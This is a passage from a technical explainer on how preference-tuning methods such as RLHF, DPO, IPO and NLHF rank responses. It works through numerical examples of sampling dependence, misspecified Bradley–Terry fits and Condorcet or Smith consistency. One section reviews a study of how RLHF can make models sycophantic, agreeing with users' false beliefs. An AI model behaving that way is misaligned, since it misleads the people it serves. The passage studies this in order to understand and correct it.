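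The theorem does not cover pairs that developers select deliberately, as Olmo 3's developers did to get wide gaps in quality. Suppose annotators compare A with B and B with C, equally often, but never A with C. Scores can fit the win rates in both pairs exactly, putting A 0.20 points above B and B 2.20 points above C. A ranks first even though B wins 67.5% of its comparisons and A only 55%, because a response's average win rate does not reliably indicate its score when responses face different opponents. If annotators instead compare A with C and B with C, but never A with B, then B ranks first, 1.79 points above A.

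### How far can sampling move a response?

Chen and colleagues answer this for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that Azar and colleagues introduced in 2024 to reduce overfitting. IPO does away with Bradley–Terry scores and maximises the policy's win rate against the sampling distribution, minus the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,z\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

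For a fixed μ, the win rate of a response is just its Borda score, so the solution has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(\mathrm{Borda}(y)/\tau\big)$$

IPO's policy thus uses the Borda scores themselves, whereas RLHF's fitted scores only share their order. Borda scores lie between zero and one, which makes IPO's policies less extreme than RLHF's, but the winner still changes with the sampling. With τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, IPO gives B 64% of the time and A 33% under equal sampling, and A 52% and B 44% when C's share is 10%.

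Chen and colleagues then prove that IPO, starting from an even reference policy, violates three conditions under any sampling distribution fixed in advance. The first is that a Condorcet winner gets the highest probability. The second is that every member of the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside it by majority, gets more probability than any response outside. The third is that if the majorities form a ranking, the probabilities follow it. The three-response example suggests why IPO violates the first condition. However small C's share, there is some table in which A's majority over B is so narrow, and B's advantage against C so large, that B gets more probability than A.

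If developers may choose the sampling after seeing the preferences, they can always put a Condorcet winner, or the Smith set, on top. Encouragingly, the distributions in the proof favour responses that annotators like, much as a decent language model does when it generates candidates. But developers would need to know a good deal about the preference table to be sure they had sampled correctly, and Chen and colleagues leave estimating it to later work.

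The full ranking is more fragile. For any number of responses above two, there is a table with a consistent majority ranking in which the best response can take any place from first to second from last, depending on the sampling distribution. It can never come last, because it beats all the others and so has a Borda score above one half, while the average Borda score under μ is always one half. For some tables with a consistent majority ranking, no sampling distribution that includes every response recovers that ranking.

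Sampling cannot change the order if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that for any three responses in majority order, the first beats the third by at least as much as it beats the second, and by at least as much as the second beats the third. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every possible opponent, and so on any weighted average over opponents. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. The table for A, B and C lacks it, because A beats C by only 60% while B beats C by 90%. Since RLHF and IPO both order responses by Borda score, these results about order also apply to RLHF, provided its fitted scores are finite.

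Even when sampling can't change the order in which IPO ranks responses, it can shift their probabilities. Suppose preferences among three responses follow Bradley–Terry with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At τ = 0.1, IPO makes the best response 7.7 times as likely as the second under equal sampling, and 9.3 times as likely if the worst response's share drops to 10%. RLHF's limit would be the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove that sampling higher-ranked responses more often widens such gaps under fairly broad conditions, including when a few good responses rank above many bad ones. The effect can compound if the tuned model supplies the responses for another round of training.

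It is unclear how often real preferences are strongly transitive. Chen and colleagues built tables for sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the rated qualities at random and converted the difference in ratings into a probability. They kept 4,924 strongly transitive tables and 118 with cycles. But tables like the one for A, B and C, which have a consistent majority ranking but aren't strongly transitive, fall into neither group. The probabilities also come from ratings, not from counting how annotators split.

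### A bias with the wrong sign

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that a misspecified fit can also reverse the direction of a bias. They study whether tuning makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they convert annotators' preference for the agreeing response into log-odds. They then measure annotator bias by averaging these log-odds, weighted by how often the model gives each response. If Bradley–Terry holds, this average is positive exactly when the fitted reward gives agreeing responses a higher mean score than correcting ones. Under a strong KL penalty, the sign of the difference between those mean scores determines whether tuning makes the model more sycophantic.

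The counterexample has two agreeing responses, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. The model produces a, b, c and d with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and developers sample pairs from the same distribution. The preferences form a cycle in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, yet the fitted reward gives agreeing responses a mean score 0.066 lower than correcting ones. The average is positive mostly because b beats d so often. The fitted scores cannot reproduce that 98% win rate because of the cycle, and they imply a probability of only 58%.

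The choice of measure matters here, because the agreeing response wins only 48% of these mixed comparisons when they are counted as plain votes, so the fitted reward matches the majority of votes. The sign of the fitted gap also changes easily, which seems more troubling. If developers sampled the four responses equally while the model's own frequencies stayed the same, the gap would be about +0.30, and light tuning would make the model more sycophantic instead of less.

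Shapira and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees the sign is correct. The average log-odds must exceed the fit's mean error on mixed pairs divided by δ(1−δ), where all the probabilities lie between δ and 1−δ. In the counterexample, this threshold is about 9, far above the average log-odds of 0.316. The guarantee is useful when annotators disagree moderately and the fit is good, but it is of little use when some comparisons are nearly unanimous.

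### Majority-vote labels

In the A, B and C example, the dependence disappears if many annotators judge each pair and developers record only the majority's verdict. In the training data, A then always beats B and C, and B always beats C. A does at least as well as B against every opponent, so A comes first however often each pair is sampled.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects already reduce labels to majority votes, treating split votes as noise. If every pair then has the same weight, the fitted reward ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. A response that wins every recorded comparison, as A does here, has no finite best-fitting score, but it still ranks first.

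Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that ordinary RLHF often works this way already, because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. Their theorem assumes that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses, though different annotators may label different pairs and the labels may form cycles. It also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score and that every pair has equal total weight. Under these assumptions, the reward model is Condorcet-consistent. It is also pairwise majority consistent, meaning that if the majorities form a ranking, the scores follow it. The theorem covers only the reward model, but Xiao and colleagues add that the tuned policy preserves the winner if the KL penalty is weak enough.

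But with one label per pair, the majority is one annotator's choice. Suppose a different randomly chosen annotator labels each of the example's three pairs. B wins both of its comparisons 40.5% of the time, A 33% and C 4%. In the remaining 22.5% of cases, the labels form a cycle. The theorem guarantees that RLHF's ranking will follow the labels it is trained on, but the Condorcet winner among those labels is more often B than A, the population's choice. If new annotators label the same pairs again, the assumption of one label per pair fails and the fit moves back towards the Borda ranking. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour under single labels largely incidental, a product of cost constraints. For data with several labels per pair, they recommend taking the majority first, which they call Copeland RLHF, and they acknowledge that this needs many more labels.

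In the example, equal sampling puts A first only when each panel has at least eleven annotators. If a fresh panel of three votes on each comparison, A wins 57% of the votes against B, barely more than with single annotators. The threshold for C's share rises from 14% to 19%, so equal sampling still puts B first. Besides costing more, large panels make a majority of 51% count as much as one of 99%, and the 40% who rank A last have no influence on the result.

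Majority votes also don't help when there is no Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the majorities must then contain a cycle. Suppose there are three responses where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with two-thirds of the votes. Under equal sampling, all three get the same Borda score. If developers draw the first response more often than the other two, the third gets the highest score because it beats the one that annotators see most. Recording only majority verdicts triples the differences between the scores, which makes the policy more extreme and leaves the ranking just as arbitrary.

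Another defence of RLHF concedes that sampling matters but disputes how much harm it does. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) compares the average usefulness of RLHF's policy across users with the best achievable. RLHF can come close to the best if developers sample the compared responses from the model they are about to tune. If they sample from a different distribution, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This result favours InstructGPT's practice of comparing mostly the starting model's own responses over Tülu 3's use of responses from many different models. However, even a small loss in average usefulness can accompany a change in which response wins, and users who preferred the other response may notice that change.

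## Does more data help when the model cannot represent every reward?

The Borda theorem assumes that every response can have its own score. In a real reward model, one set of weights produces all the scores, so raising one response's score also shifts others. The same is true of the probabilities in a policy trained with DPO. A restricted model may be unable to represent the true scores even if Bradley–Terry holds exactly. More comparisons then bring it closer to the best fit it can represent, which may still rank responses wrongly.

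Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what the best fit is for DPO. With unlimited data, the DPO loss equals a constant plus

$$\sum_{y,z} n(y,z)\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P(y\succ z)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r_\pi(y)-r_\pi(z)\big)\Big)$$

Here n(y,z) is the number of times annotators compare y with z, r_π(y) is the policy's implied score (τ times its log-ratio), and d_KL is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities. DPO projects the true scores onto the set of scores the policy can express, weighting each pair by its comparison count. If the policy can express the true scores, every term can be zero, so the counts don't matter. Otherwise the fit favours pairs that are compared more often, as it does when preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry.

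### A policy with one adjustable number

Gopalan and colleagues show how badly this can fail, using an example with a best, middle and worst response whose true scores are 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, in that order. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response a third of the time. A negative θ moves probability from the middle response to the best one, and a positive θ does the reverse.

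With u = τθ, the implied scores are −u, u and 0, up to a constant. Each pair on its own would favour a different u:

| Pair | True gap | Gap the policy implies | Best u for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best over middle | 1 | −2u | −0.5 |
| Best over worst | 2 | −u | −2 |
| Middle over worst | 1 | u | 1 |

Two pairs pull u in the right direction and the third pulls it in the wrong one. Which side wins depends on the counts. With τ = 1, the results are:

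| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons middle against worst | 16% | 54% | 30% | 1.87 |
| RLHF with the true scores | 66% | 9% | 25% | 2.42 |

If comparisons of the middle response with the worst make up more than about 65% of the data, and the other two pairs are equally common, DPO makes the model give its best response less often than before tuning and lowers its average score. This happens even though the labels are unlimited and follow Bradley–Terry, and the optimisation is exact.

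RLHF does better because it learns the reward and the policy in separate steps. An unrestricted reward model recovers the true scores whatever the counts, and the policy then learns from the scores of its own responses. RLHF would lose this advantage if its reward model could express only the scores −u, u and 0, because the reward model would then converge to the same u as DPO, and RLHF would end at the same policy.

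The problem arises even with good coverage. Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO needs global coverage, meaning a limit on how many times more likely any policy in the class can make a response than the reference policy does. In the example, that ratio never exceeds three. Annotators also compare all three pairs an unlimited number of times, even in the lopsided dataset. Coverage ensures that the data contain information about every response, but the fit still has to accept more error on one pair to reduce it on another, and coverage doesn't determine that balance.

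The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied score of each response in the training data. These numbers can represent only the part of the reward that would not affect RLHF's first small step away from the reference policy. In the example, that step depends only on the difference between the best and middle responses, so those two must get the same added number. Adding 2.5 to each of them and 1 to the worst response, with u = −0.5, reproduces the true scores exactly, so every pair fits and the counts no longer affect the result.

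Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO matches RLHF when the KL penalty is strong. With τ = 1, AuxDPO gives the best response 51% of the time, more often than either DPO policy but less often than RLHF, which does so 66% of the time. They also tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on the exam-style questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. On law questions, DPO lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%. These large differences don't establish that misspecification limited DPO's accuracy, because AuxDPO also adds two free numbers per comparison, which could help by absorbing noise in the labels.

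### Does the equivalence also depend on the reference policy?

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum requires a policy that can represent any distribution, and the one-number policy can't. The further condition that Yang and colleagues propose, that RLHF's optimum must favour the preferred responses, amounts to a requirement on the reference policy. For every pair in the data, it must satisfy

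$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} \;>\; -\,\frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\tau}$$

Suppose there are two responses, the better one scores one point higher, and the reference policy produces it only 10% of the time. The left-hand side is then −2.2, so the condition holds only if τ is below about 0.46.

Yang and colleagues conclude that when the condition fails, the two methods optimise fundamentally different objectives, with DPO seeking only an improvement relative to the reference policy. That seems too strong, because the condition also fails in the earlier example where both methods end at 40%. The inequality is better read as the condition for their shared optimum to favour the better response. It also doesn't guarantee that the methods are equivalent when the policy is restricted. In the three-response example, every pair satisfies the inequality because an even reference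 policy makes the left-hand side zero, yet DPO with lopsided counts moves in the opposite direction to RLHF.

Their point about training is more persuasive. DPO puts less weight on a pair as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other. In the two-response case with τ = 1, the weight on a correctly labelled comparison starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 by the time the responses are equally likely. So even if the labels are unanimous and would keep raising the better response's probability, training could stall while the worse response is still more likely.

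Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a term to RLHF's objective that favours making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. In the DPO-style loss, this term becomes a margin, an extra lead that the preferred response must have over the rejected one. They prove that with a large enough margin, every preferred response in the data ends up more likely than its rejected counterpart. This is impossible when annotators disagree and the data contain the same pair in both orders. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%, with 90% confidence intervals that come close to overlapping but don't.

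### What a low loss guarantees

Wills and colleagues add a third source of excess loss, sampling error, to the two described earlier (the model's limited capacity, and preferences that no scores can fit). More data reduces only the sampling error, and a larger network reduces only the error from limited capacity.

To measure how far preferences depart from Bradley–Terry, they add up the log-odds around a triangle of responses. For the original table of A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.20, 2.20 and −0.41, which sum to 1.99. Under Bradley–Terry the sum would be zero, because score differences cancel around a loop. They call the average squared sum over random triples the triangle-curl, and prove that the unavoidable excess loss is at most one twenty-fourth of it. If the three responses are sampled equally often, the limit for this table is 0.037, and the actual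 excess is 0.026.

They also show that a model's accuracy in predicting annotators' choices falls short of the best possible accuracy by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.026 allows a shortfall of up to 23 percentage points, but the best-fitting scores for the table lose only about 2, because they rank B above A. The bound on capacity error is also loose for realistic inputs. If 1,000 numbers describe each prompt and response, and the best scores vary smoothly with them, roughly doubling both the depth and the width of the network lowers that bound by only about half a percent.

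*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) examines whether a low logistic loss implies a low ranking error, which is the share of comparisons that the model orders wrongly. Its result seems at first to contradict the accuracy bound. The logistic loss is a surrogate, a smooth substitute for the ranking error, which is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. A surrogate is H-consistent for a class of models H if bringing its loss close to the lowest achievable in H guarantees that the ranking error is also close to its lowest in H.

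Mohri and Zhong prove that the usual surrogate losses fail this test for classes they call equicontinuous. In such a class, for any gap, however small, there are two responses, such as near-synonyms, whose scores no model can separate by that much. Suppose every annotator prefers y to z, but no model in the class can put their scores more than 0.01 apart. The best model has a loss of 0.688. A model that scores z higher by 0.01 has a loss of 0.698, which is only 0.01 worse, but it is wrong every time. Other pairs force the gap to be even smaller, so for any excess loss above zero, there is a dataset on which a model can come that close to the best possible loss and still be wrong every time.

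The two results are compatible because they measure excess loss from different baselines. Wills and colleagues measure it from the best conceivable predictor, which would have no loss on a unanimous pair, so the wrong model's excess is about 0.70 and their bound allows any error rate. Mohri and Zhong measure it from the best model in the class. If the loss levels off, a developer may have evidence that training is close to that best model, but not that the trained model ranks close pairs correctly.

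It is less clear how far this applies to real language models. A network whose weights can grow without limit can eventually separate any two responses it distinguishes at all, and the class of such networks isn't equicontinuous. Mohri and Zhong prove that DPO's loss is consistent in a setting of this kind, with finitely many pairs, labels that never conflict, and scores that can be scaled up indefinitely. Real labels do conflict, and fine-tuning may also restrict how far the scores can move, particularly with low-rank adaptation, which trains only small additions to the network's weights.

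The proposed remedy is again a margin, which replaces the loss on a score gap with the loss on the gap minus γ. This penalises the model until the preferred response scores comfortably higher. The resulting bound on ranking error includes an extra term for the model's inability to reach the margin. For the near-synonyms above, a margin of 1 leaves this term at 0.99, so the bound still permits an error rate of 99%. The margin is useful for pairs that the model can separate, but it also changes what the scores mean. If 73% of annotators prefer one response, the gap converges to 1 under ordinary logistic loss, but to about 1.65 with a margin of 1.

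A fixed margin also forces artificial differences between responses that say nearly the same thing. Mohri and Zhong therefore propose structure-aware DPO, which makes the margin proportional to how different the two responses are in meaning. When they tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the score gap exceeded its target on 72% of test pairs with this method and on 58% with ordinary DPO. The new loss trains for something close to this measure, so the result is only weak evidence that the rankings are better.

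### How a unanimous preference can lose

A restricted model can fail because of lopsided counts or unreachable scores, but it can also reverse a preference that every annotator shares. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves this for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features, even when the model has every annotator's full ranking and all pairs count equally.

The construction has three responses and a near-copy of each. In a numerical version, 70% of annotators weight the two features by 1 and 3, and the other 30% weight them by −1 and 0. Minimising the logistic loss gives the scores in the last column:

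| Response | Features | Rank for the 70% | Rank for the 30% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2, 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.15 |
| D′ | 1.9, 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.09 |
| E | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.61 |
| E′ | 0.9, 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.56 |
| F′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 5 | 1 | −0.05 |
| F | 0, 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Every annotator prefers F′ to F, but the model gives F the higher score. The fitted weights are 0.53 and 0.08, and F′ would score higher only if the second weight were more than twice the first. But 12 of the 15 pairs compare responses from different groups, and the model fits those pairs mainly through the first feature. F and F′ have almost the same features, so ranking them in the wrong order adds only 0.025 to the loss on that pair compared with a tie. Correcting the order would increase the loss on the other pairs by more than it reduced the loss on this one.

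The model can represent the right order, since weights of 1 and 3 reproduce the majority's whole ranking. The error comes from combining a restricted model with a loss that rewards wider score gaps as well as correct order. If each response had its own score, the fitted ranking would follow the Borda scores and place F′ above F.

Changing the loss doesn't help much. The theorem covers the usual convex losses, including the hinge loss, which stops penalising a pair once the preferred response has a sufficient lead. Majority-vote labels would restore the right ranking in this example, but *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that every linear rule that uses only the majorities reverses a unanimous preference in some population. The rule proposed in that paper considers only linear rankings that respect all unanimous preferences, then fills each place in turn with the eligible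 response that wins the most majority contests. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm based on linear programming whose reward respects both unanimous preferences and a consistent majority ranking.

Neural reward models are rarely linear in fixed features, because developers usually train the features too. But Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that the failure also occurs with richer classes of reward. They add that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but that the failure matters because it indicates that a method can fail to reflect even the strongest possible agreement. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy also found that suitable weights on the comparisons can prevent the failure. So although weights cause the problem in DPO's projection, they can also help fix it if developers choose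 them deliberately.

### Preference models with limited capacity

A preference model avoids the error that arises when Bradley–Terry fails, because its log-odds don't have to sum to zero around a triangle. It can still have errors from sampling and limited capacity. Dong and colleagues give an example with a two-to-one cycle of three responses, like the earlier one. If the model's features are identical for the first and third responses, a reward model must give them equal scores and a preference model must predict an even split between them, so both get that pair wrong. With features that distinguish all three responses, a preference model can match the whole cycle, but a reward model still can't.

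The unanimity failure can affect preference models too. A preference model that computes its log-odds as a weighted sum of the differences between two responses' features is equivalent to a linear reward model, so it would also rank F above F′. A somewhat richer model may avoid this failure. In that example, adding one term that depends on the features of both responses at once is enough to rank F′ above F, but this doesn't guarantee that larger preference models always match unanimous preferences.

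The argument about near-synonyms also applies here. If no preference model in the class can move its prediction for a pair more than slightly away from one half, predicting the wrong side of one half adds almost nothing to the loss. NLHF's KL penalty also keeps it close to the reference policy. In the two-response case where the better response starts at 10%, NLHF favours that response only if τ is below about 0.105, compared with 0.46 for RLHF. The same τ restricts NLHF more because its payoff is a win probability, and 73% is only 0.23 above an even split.

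If the preference model is accurate, DPO's reversal in the three-response example has no exact counterpart in NLHF, because the counts of the three pairs affect neither the game's payoffs nor the policy trained on them, even when that policy has only one parameter. However, a restricted policy class may not contain a policy that no other member beats. The minimax theorem assumes that players can mix strategies freely, but a mixture of two policies from a restricted class may lie outside that class.

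If the preference model itself is restricted, how often each pair is compared matters again. The model's cross-entropy loss is the same weighted sum as DPO's, with its predicted probability in place of σ of a score gap, so it again fits common pairs most accurately. Two teams that sample the same responses at different rates could then learn different preference models, and hence different NLHF policies, however many comparisons they collect.

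## Why should game-theoretic methods depend less on the data?

Two teams that sample response pairs differently will still get the same policy from NLHF if they have unlimited comparisons and their preference models can represent any preference table. Munos and colleagues present this as one of the main reasons to prefer NLHF to RLHF. Their argument is based on the fact that a reward model scores one response at a time, whereas a preference model takes both responses in a pair as input.

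### One input or two

A response's fitted score depends on the other responses in the data, just as a chess rating depends on which opponents a player has faced. This is why RLHF's scores reproduce Borda scores against the sampling distribution. Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable when the Bradley–Terry model fails, and Chen and colleagues prove the same for DPO.

The proof by Munos and colleagues takes a pair that the fitted scores get wrong and samples one of its two responses more often. In the example of A, B and C, scores fitted under equal sampling predict that A beats B 43% of the time, when the true figure is 55%. Suppose developers instead draw B two-thirds of the time and A and C one-sixth each. A's true Borda score is then 0.55, but the old scores predict 0.49. The best fit requires these two values to match, so retraining must change the scores.

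A preference model doesn't need this implicit background, because the opponent is one of its inputs. For a pair y and z, let p be the true preference probability, q the model's prediction and n the number of comparisons. With plenty of labels, the pair contributes

$$-n\big[p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)\big]$$

to the cross-entropy loss. The derivative with respect to q is

$$n\,\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)},$$

which is zero only at q = p. The count n makes the loss steeper or flatter but doesn't move its minimum. If the model can set q separately for each pair, the total loss is smallest when every pair is at its own minimum. The model therefore learns 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90 whether C makes up a third of the sampled responses or a tenth.

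A reward model minimises the same kind of sum but cannot fit each pair separately. Three responses form three pairs, but their scores have only two independent gaps. With 100 responses, there are 4,950 pairs and only 99 independent gaps. The counts therefore matter when Bradley–Terry fails, but the reward model is as insensitive to them as a preference model when it holds. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* adds that RLHF and NLHF choose the same response if Bradley–Terry holds and the KL penalty is negligible.

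The equilibrium depends only on the learned table, so it doesn't change with the sampling distribution either. In the example, the equilibrium is always to answer A, under every sampling distribution that includes all three responses. Against a policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, always answering A wins with probability 0.5a + 0.55b + 0.60c. This is more than one half unless a = 1, so every other policy loses to always answering A.

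The result would be the same if C were missing from the data. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* presents this kind of robustness to irrelevant alternatives as one of the main advantages of maximal lotteries. RLHF, by contrast, switches from A to B once C is common enough in the sample.

### What the argument assumes

The derivation minimises the expected loss, so it assumes unlimited labels. It also assumes that the model can represent any preference table, since otherwise fitting some pairs more accurately can again make others less accurate. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with finite data or approximate models, "the learned preference model may still depend on the data distribution". They call preference models "essentially" invariant, a word Munos defines in his 2024 slides, *NashLLMs*, as meaning infinite data and no approximation.

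Annotators must also compare every pair that matters. When n is zero, the loss is the same whatever the model predicts for that pair. Which pairs matter depends on the preferences. In the example, comparing A with B and A with C is enough to establish that A wins, whatever the value of P(B≻C), which matters so much to RLHF. Real prompts have too many possible responses to compare every pair, so in practice the model has to generalise.

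The pairs don't have to be drawn independently from one distribution, which the Borda theorem required. Developers can choose pairs with a wide gap in quality, as Olmo 3's developers did, without changing what an unrestricted preference model learns about those pairs. But they must choose the pairs before seeing which response was preferred. If they discarded half of the comparisons that A lost to B, A's share of wins against B in the data would rise from 55% to 71%.

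The annotator population must also stay the same, and which annotators answer must not depend on the pair. If experts compared A with B while crowd workers judged the other pairs, the table would combine two populations and might not describe either. The equilibrium is invariant to how often annotators see each pair, so a different mix of annotators can still change it.

The KL penalty gives the sampling distribution another way to affect the result. Munos and colleagues suggest that the reference policy may be the one that generated the training data. If so, changing how developers sample also changes the policy that the penalty pulls towards. With the penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

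$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(P(y\succ\pi^*)/\tau\big).$$

With τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, NLHF gives A 55% of the time, B 40% and C 5%, regardless of how often annotators saw each pair. If the developers sample A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%, and use that distribution as the reference policy, NLHF gives A 60% of the time, B 38% and C 1%. This is a small change compared with RLHF, whose most frequent answer switches from B to A even when the reference policy stays the same.

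A strong penalty can also change the winner. With an even reference policy, A comes first only if τ is below about 0.23. Above that, both players stay so close to the reference policy that C remains a common opponent, and B does better against C than A does. As the penalty grows, each response's payoff approaches its Borda score against the reference policy. So NLHF is guaranteed to choose the Condorcet winner only if there is no penalty or the penalty is weak enough.

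### When no response beats all the others

Every table has a Smith set, even if it has no Condorcet winner. This is the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the set's only member. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, without a KL penalty or exact ties, every NLHF equilibrium uses only responses from the Smith set, a property called Smith consistency.

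Suppose a policy gives responses from the Smith set 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time gives a weak response that wins only 40% of comparisons with each of them. An opponent can copy the policy but leave out the weak response, scaling up the rest in proportion. Against this opponent, the policy's Smith-set responses win half the time on average, because they face the same mixture, and the weak response wins 40% of the time. The policy therefore wins 49% overall, so it can't be an equilibrium.

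The equilibrium can leave out some of the Smith set. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle, each beating the next by two to one. A fourth beats the first by two to one and loses to the other two by the same margin. All four belong to the Smith set, but the only equilibrium assigns a probability of one third to each of the first three and zero to the fourth, which wins 44% of comparisons with that mixture.

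IPO offers a weaker guarantee than NLHF. Chen and colleagues showed that IPO is only guaranteed to rank the Smith set above the other responses if developers tailor the sampling to the preferences. Even then, the other responses keep some probability. Without a penalty, NLHF gives them zero probability under any sampling distribution that meets the premises.

### How likely are cycles?

Majority preferences can be put in order, and so represented by scores, only if they contain no cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that when a fixed number of annotators, at least three, each rank every response, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The theorem therefore does not cover what happens as developers collect more judgements on a given set of responses.

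It covers two ways of generating the annotators' rankings: one where every ranking is equally likely, and the Luce model, where each response has a positive weight. In the Luce model, an annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, so no response can become overwhelmingly better than the rest.

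In both models, the annotator population has no majority cycle. When all rankings are equally likely, the population is evenly split on every pair. Under the Luce model, an annotator ranks y above z with probability equal to y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry model. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, 67% prefer the first response to the second, 67% the second to the third, and 80% the first to the third. With these weights, three randomly chosen annotators still produce a majority cycle 2.5% of the time, but cycles almost never occur in a large enough panel.

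The theorem matters to a developer who treats a few annotators as the whole population they want to serve. It is much weaker evidence that RLHF would face cycles if thousands of people judged the same responses. The paper's one estimate for whole populations is that about 6% of mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses produce a cycle, if every mix is equally likely. Real populations don't arise this way, so the estimate mainly shows that cycles don't require very unusual preferences.

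The same caution applies to the diversity of NLHF's responses. Without ties or a penalty, NLHF gives a mixture of responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. With three annotators, the probability that a winner exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. The paper presents the mixture as an opportunity to preserve minority preferences. Under the Luce model, though, the mixture would reflect which annotators happened to be on the panel, because with unlimited annotators NLHF would always give the response with the highest weight.

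### Changing the payoffs

Learned preference models make errors, so it matters how far the payoffs can differ from the true probabilities before the guarantees fail. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu et al., 2025) replaces the payoff P(y≻z) with Ψ(P(y≻z)), where Ψ can represent either a deliberate redesign or a model's systematic error. The paper proves that the game still selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) for t above ½ and strictly less than Ψ(½) for t below ½.

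A preference model could therefore give a probability of 0.51 or 0.99 for A over B instead of 0.55 without changing the equilibrium, provided A still beats C. This is an advantage over RLHF, whose scores depend on the size of every margin. But an error that lowered the probability by just over five percentage points, to below 0.5, would make B the winner.

Smith consistency requires more. For any Ψ that is continuous at one half, the condition is

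$$\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\,\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for all } t, \qquad \Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t<\tfrac12.$$

The equation requires the gain from winning by a given margin to equal the loss from losing by it. The original probabilities and log-odds both satisfy this condition. Log-odds give the same objective as unpenalised RLHF when Bradley–Terry holds, but they also work when Bradley–Terry doesn't hold.

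Squaring the probabilities preserves Condorcet winners, but the equation no longer holds. Suppose there are two groups of three responses. Each group forms a cycle with 90% majorities, and every response in the first group beats every response in the second by 55 to 45. The first group is the Smith set, but the solution with squared payoffs still gives responses from the second group 26% of the time. Because squaring exaggerates the 90% wins, a comparison within a group has an average payoff of 0.36, while beating the other group has a payoff of only 0.30.

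A preference model can break the equation by accident. If its answer depends on which response comes first in the input, its probabilities for y over z and z over y may not add up to one. Shi and colleagues report that several preference models in use, including those of Munos and colleagues, don't guarantee that these probabilities add up to one. Developers can fix this by running the model in both orders and averaging the two estimates of P(y≻z), which takes twice the compute.

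A preference-matching policy gives responses in the proportions in which people prefer them. If two responses have a score gap of one under Bradley–Terry, 73% of annotators prefer the better one, so this policy would give it 73% of the time, whereas unpenalised NLHF always gives it. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth Ψ makes the matching policy the game's unique solution in general, even when Bradley–Terry holds. The proof assumes that the payoff for a pair of responses cannot depend on the total number of responses. They also give a payoff that uses this number and does match the proportions, but nobody knows the number for a real language model.

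RLHF can match preferences in the special case where τ = 1 and the reference policy is uniform, because its solution then gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. A KL penalty doesn't do the same for NLHF. With two responses and a uniform reference policy, setting τ to 0.231 matches a 73% preference, but when the preference is 88%, the same setting gives the preferred response a probability of only 84%.

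### Letting one player move second

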